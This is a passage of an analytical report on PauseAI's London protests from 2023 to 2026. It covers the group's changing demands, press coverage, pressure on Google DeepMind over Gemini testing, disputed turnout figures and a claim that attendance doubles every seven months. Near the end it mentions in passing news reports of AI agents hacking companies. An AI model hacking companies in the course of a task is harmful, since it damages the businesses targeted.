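The government wanted to test finished models, while PauseAI wanted controls before anyone trained them. Clifford told MPs that neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what a new model would be able to do. This supports PauseAI's case, because testers might discover a dangerous ability only after a company had built the model, when someone could already steal or misuse it. But it also creates a problem for PauseAI. If nobody can predict which training runs are dangerous, a government has to stop many harmless ones to prevent the dangerous ones.

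### How the demand changed

The London volunteers kept asking for a halt, but they changed what it covered at nearly every protest for which a demand is on record. A critic of the October protests had argued almost the opposite on LessWrong, that protest locks a movement into its positions. Another reader complained that a pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 was far too mild to attract people who usually go to protests, because they would want to get rid of companies' AI altogether. By November PauseAI had moved some way in that direction, asking for an explicitly indefinite pause that covered research as well as training.

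| Protest | Addressed to | What should stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: DeepMind and UCL | AI companies | AGI development, or systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No end date, or until researchers solve alignment |
| 8 June: Parliament Square | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 29 June: Office for AI | Rishi Sunak | "More dangerous" AI systems in the UK | At least until the summit |
| 13 and 18 July: Foreign Office | UN Security Council | The largest training runs worldwide | Not stated |
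| 21 October: Parliament Square | Governments, companies and summit guests | The building of superintelligence, through a global moratorium | Not stated |
| 1 November: Bletchley Park | Governments, companies and summit guests | Frontier AI research and development, and the creation of superintelligence | Indefinitely |

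## What the protests achieved

PauseAI's published plan for the first protest had four aims: to call for a moratorium on AGI development, make the public aware of the threat, put social pressure on Google DeepMind and other AI companies, and build momentum for a social movement. The London volunteers did not win a pause in 2023, and there is little sign that they changed what any company did. They got some press coverage. Their clearest success was the movement itself, although it hardly grew for nearly two years.

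### Press coverage

By early 2024, PauseAI listed ten items of media coverage on its website. Two, from The Verge and the business magazine Fortune, are almost certainly the reports of Sam Altman's visit to UCL. The Politico item covers the Brussels protest, and two podcasts are interviews with Meindertsma. The Time item is an opinion piece by PauseAI rather than coverage. PauseAI described the Wired item only as an article on "PauseAI and the protests", and gave no subject for those from Euronews, CryptoRank and InfoSecurity Magazine. Some of these may also mention London.

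PauseAI's most prominent London coverage came from the protest at UCL, which it did not formally run. About six protesters got into two international publications because journalists were already there to hear Altman. There are no known press reports of the protests outside government offices in June and July.

PauseAI left out the local papers, including Foot's report from the DeepMind stall and Rowley's from Bletchley Park. Kahn mentioned the DeepMind picket in passing in *Fortune* on 24 May 2023, two days before Foot's story appeared in the *Camden New Journal*. Foot's story is still the only known account from the stall. Two years later, Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the *Journal*'s sister paper, the *Islington Tribune*, was "the only media to report on the group's protest in 2023", which is not quite right given Kahn's earlier mention.

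A week after Foot's claim, Loubser wrote more cautiously in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the Tribune had "first reported" on the movement in 2023. That is fair if Loubser meant only that the paper's own coverage began then.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the protests made Londoners more aware of the risks of AI. The protests' effect would have been hard to isolate, because the FLI letter, the statement on extinction and the summit also put the subject in the news that year.

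### Pressure on companies

No AI company is known to have changed its plans because of the protests. DeepMind gave Foot no comment in 2023, and Altman spent about a minute with the protesters.

The group later returned to DeepMind with a narrower request. On 30 June 2025, according to PauseAI, it asked Google only to "honour the promises they've already made". Google had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and PauseAI accused it of breaking them by releasing a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the promised report on safety testing. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a moratorium, but a company could grant this request without giving up its business.

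PauseAI followed the protest with an open letter making the same accusation. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that sixty British lawmakers had signed it by late August. Miller pointed out in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review of the group's work, that Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release. Google may have intended to do that anyway, but it is still better evidence of the group's influence than anything from 2023. Any influence probably came more from the lawmakers' names than from the size of the crowd.

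The organisers also saw progress in Demis Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause if others joined. In the invitation to a march in February 2026, PauseAI asked the heads of every other AI company to say the same and told supporters that "the next win" should not take long, which suggests they counted his statement as the first. There is no evidence that the protests prompted it.

### From two people to a few hundred

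Alistair organised the first protest, and Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us", Miller later confirmed to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

A year later, on 13 May 2024, "20 or so" people protested outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as part of a day of protests across 13 countries (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*). Gideon Futerman, who had protested at UCL, gave a speech, and a freelance writer said demand for freelance writing had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out. In February 2025, Valentine Jones also found around 20 people in Parliament Square, calling for an "AI Pause Treaty".

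The protest at DeepMind in June 2025 was larger, but it is unclear by how much. PauseAI's sign-up page showed 100 people going. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* put the turnout at about 60, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* put it at about 75. PauseAI called it the "biggest protest yet" without giving a number.

Not all of the protesters were Londoners. That month PauseAI held a conference in London for about 60 volunteers from around the world, and Loubser met a protester who had flown in from Philadelphia. Miller has written that the group uses conferences to "bootstrap" protests, because people sign up more readily for a speaker event than for a protest. This is a sensible way to increase turnout, but it makes turnout a poor measure of support in London.

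On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through King's Cross with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly against the harm AI already does. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported an estimated peak of 300 people and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300". Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, described a group of 100 at the rally beforehand. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands". Miller said the estimate of 300 was "highly uncertain" because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

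| Date | Place | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot |
| May 2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About 20 | Gordon |
| February 2025 | Parliament Square | About 20 | Valentine Jones |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | About 60 to 75 | *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*; a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* |
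| February 2026 | King's Cross, with Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |

Many of the marchers in 2026 had come for reasons other than a pause. Transformer found that people often talked about data centres and water, and several illustrators were there because they feared AI would replace them. One attendee wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the march seemed to be mostly about dislike of billionaire technology executives, and that they would probably skip another joint event with a group they disliked. Miller considered the march a great success because it brought together two camps that had long opposed each other.

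### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller claimed in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Starting from two people in May 2023, that rate gives about 52 by February 2026, but the march that month was nearly six times as big. Starting from 20 people in May 2024, the same rate gives about 160, close to half the size of the march. But it also gives nearly 50 for February 2025, when only about 20 people came.

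A commenter whom Miller addressed as Michael raised much the same problem. Miller had written that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented on the march, so Michael counted 150 people for PauseAI rather than 300. This gave turnouts of 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, or about one doubling every ten months. Michael also took the turnout in November 2023 to be the same as in May 2024. If that is right, about 20 people went to Bletchley Park, for which no other headcount is known.

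Miller replied that the comments were "basically valid" and that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. He thought 150 was a bit low, since many people had come for both groups, and maintained that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

He also said turnout was poor in February 2025 because he had been busy and had put far less work into that protest, and that attendance was "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". This is a reasonable excuse, but it weakens the larger theory behind the claim. Miller expects AI progress itself to be the main driver of growth, because each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they start to worry, and better AI provides it. If turnout depends heavily on how hard the organisers work, the figures partly measure their effort.

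The dates fit that reading. Miller began to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK in about spring 2025, and nearly all the growth since May 2024 came after that. Five counts, one disputed and another from a joint march, are enough to show that the crowds were much bigger in 2026 than in 2023, but not whether they grew exponentially at a steady rate or jumped when the group got a nearly full-time organiser and then a partner.

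Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, but did not name the city. If the rally was in London, attendance had more than tripled in nine months, faster than Miller's rate.

### Do small protests matter?

Before the October 2023 protests, the organisers argued in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that money and intellectual support cannot replace turning up, because people instinctively understand what a crowd means. But people also notice when a crowd is very small, and a passer-by who saw two men at a table on Handyside Street could reasonably have concluded that hardly anyone was worried.

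There is better evidence that the first protest helped recruit organisers. Stewart called it, and Miller, who attended, went on to run the British chapter. He might have done so anyway, but this is the most direct link between the 2023 protests and anything that came later. He says the chapter now has about 20 volunteers who each give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably come to events. It costs around £100,000 a year to run.

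The group has also begun to reach Parliament. Miller believes three MPs used its notes in a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, has tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. But when the group showed a documentary about AI legislation in Parliament, only about two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff came.

Campaigners sometimes look to the European protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s as a model. Small groups drew a lot of attention by staging stunts and destroying trial crops, and by the end of the decade the European Union had in effect stopped approving new ones. But these groups had advantages that the London volunteers lacked in 2023. The "mad cow" crisis had already damaged public trust in food regulation, green parties were in government in several countries, and supermarkets could drop the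 ingredients without customers missing them. A single country could also keep a crop out of its own fields, while a pause on AI probably needs several governments to agree.

Political support for a pause is still limited. The lawmakers who signed the letter about Gemini asked Google to keep its word, which they could do without wanting AI development to stop. In February 2026, Miller complained to PauseAI that the British government had produced no new AI safety legislation, "not even a consultation".

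Miller hopes that a serious but survivable AI disaster will alarm millions of people, and that PauseAI UK will be ready to bring a million of them to Westminster. Michael put the chance of this plan working at about 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government then acts. Miller put the chance of such a disaster at 30% and thought the government would be fairly likely to respond. All these figures are guesses. If "fairly likely" means 50%, using Miller's two raises the estimate fifteenfold, to 7.5%. Michael also pointed out that a protest on that scale might happen without PauseAI.

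Events in September 2026 somewhat resembled Miller's scenario. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) traced a protest at Downing Street that week to one such warning, from a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. "Suddenly the message clicks", Miller told Foot. No protest had brought in supporters that quickly, but the new supporters had an established campaign to join, which they would not have had in May 2023.

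Miller seems to have been encouraged by the early years. At the King's Cross march, he told Transformer that "what seemed like a tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this", and that the march would itself look tiny beside what came next.
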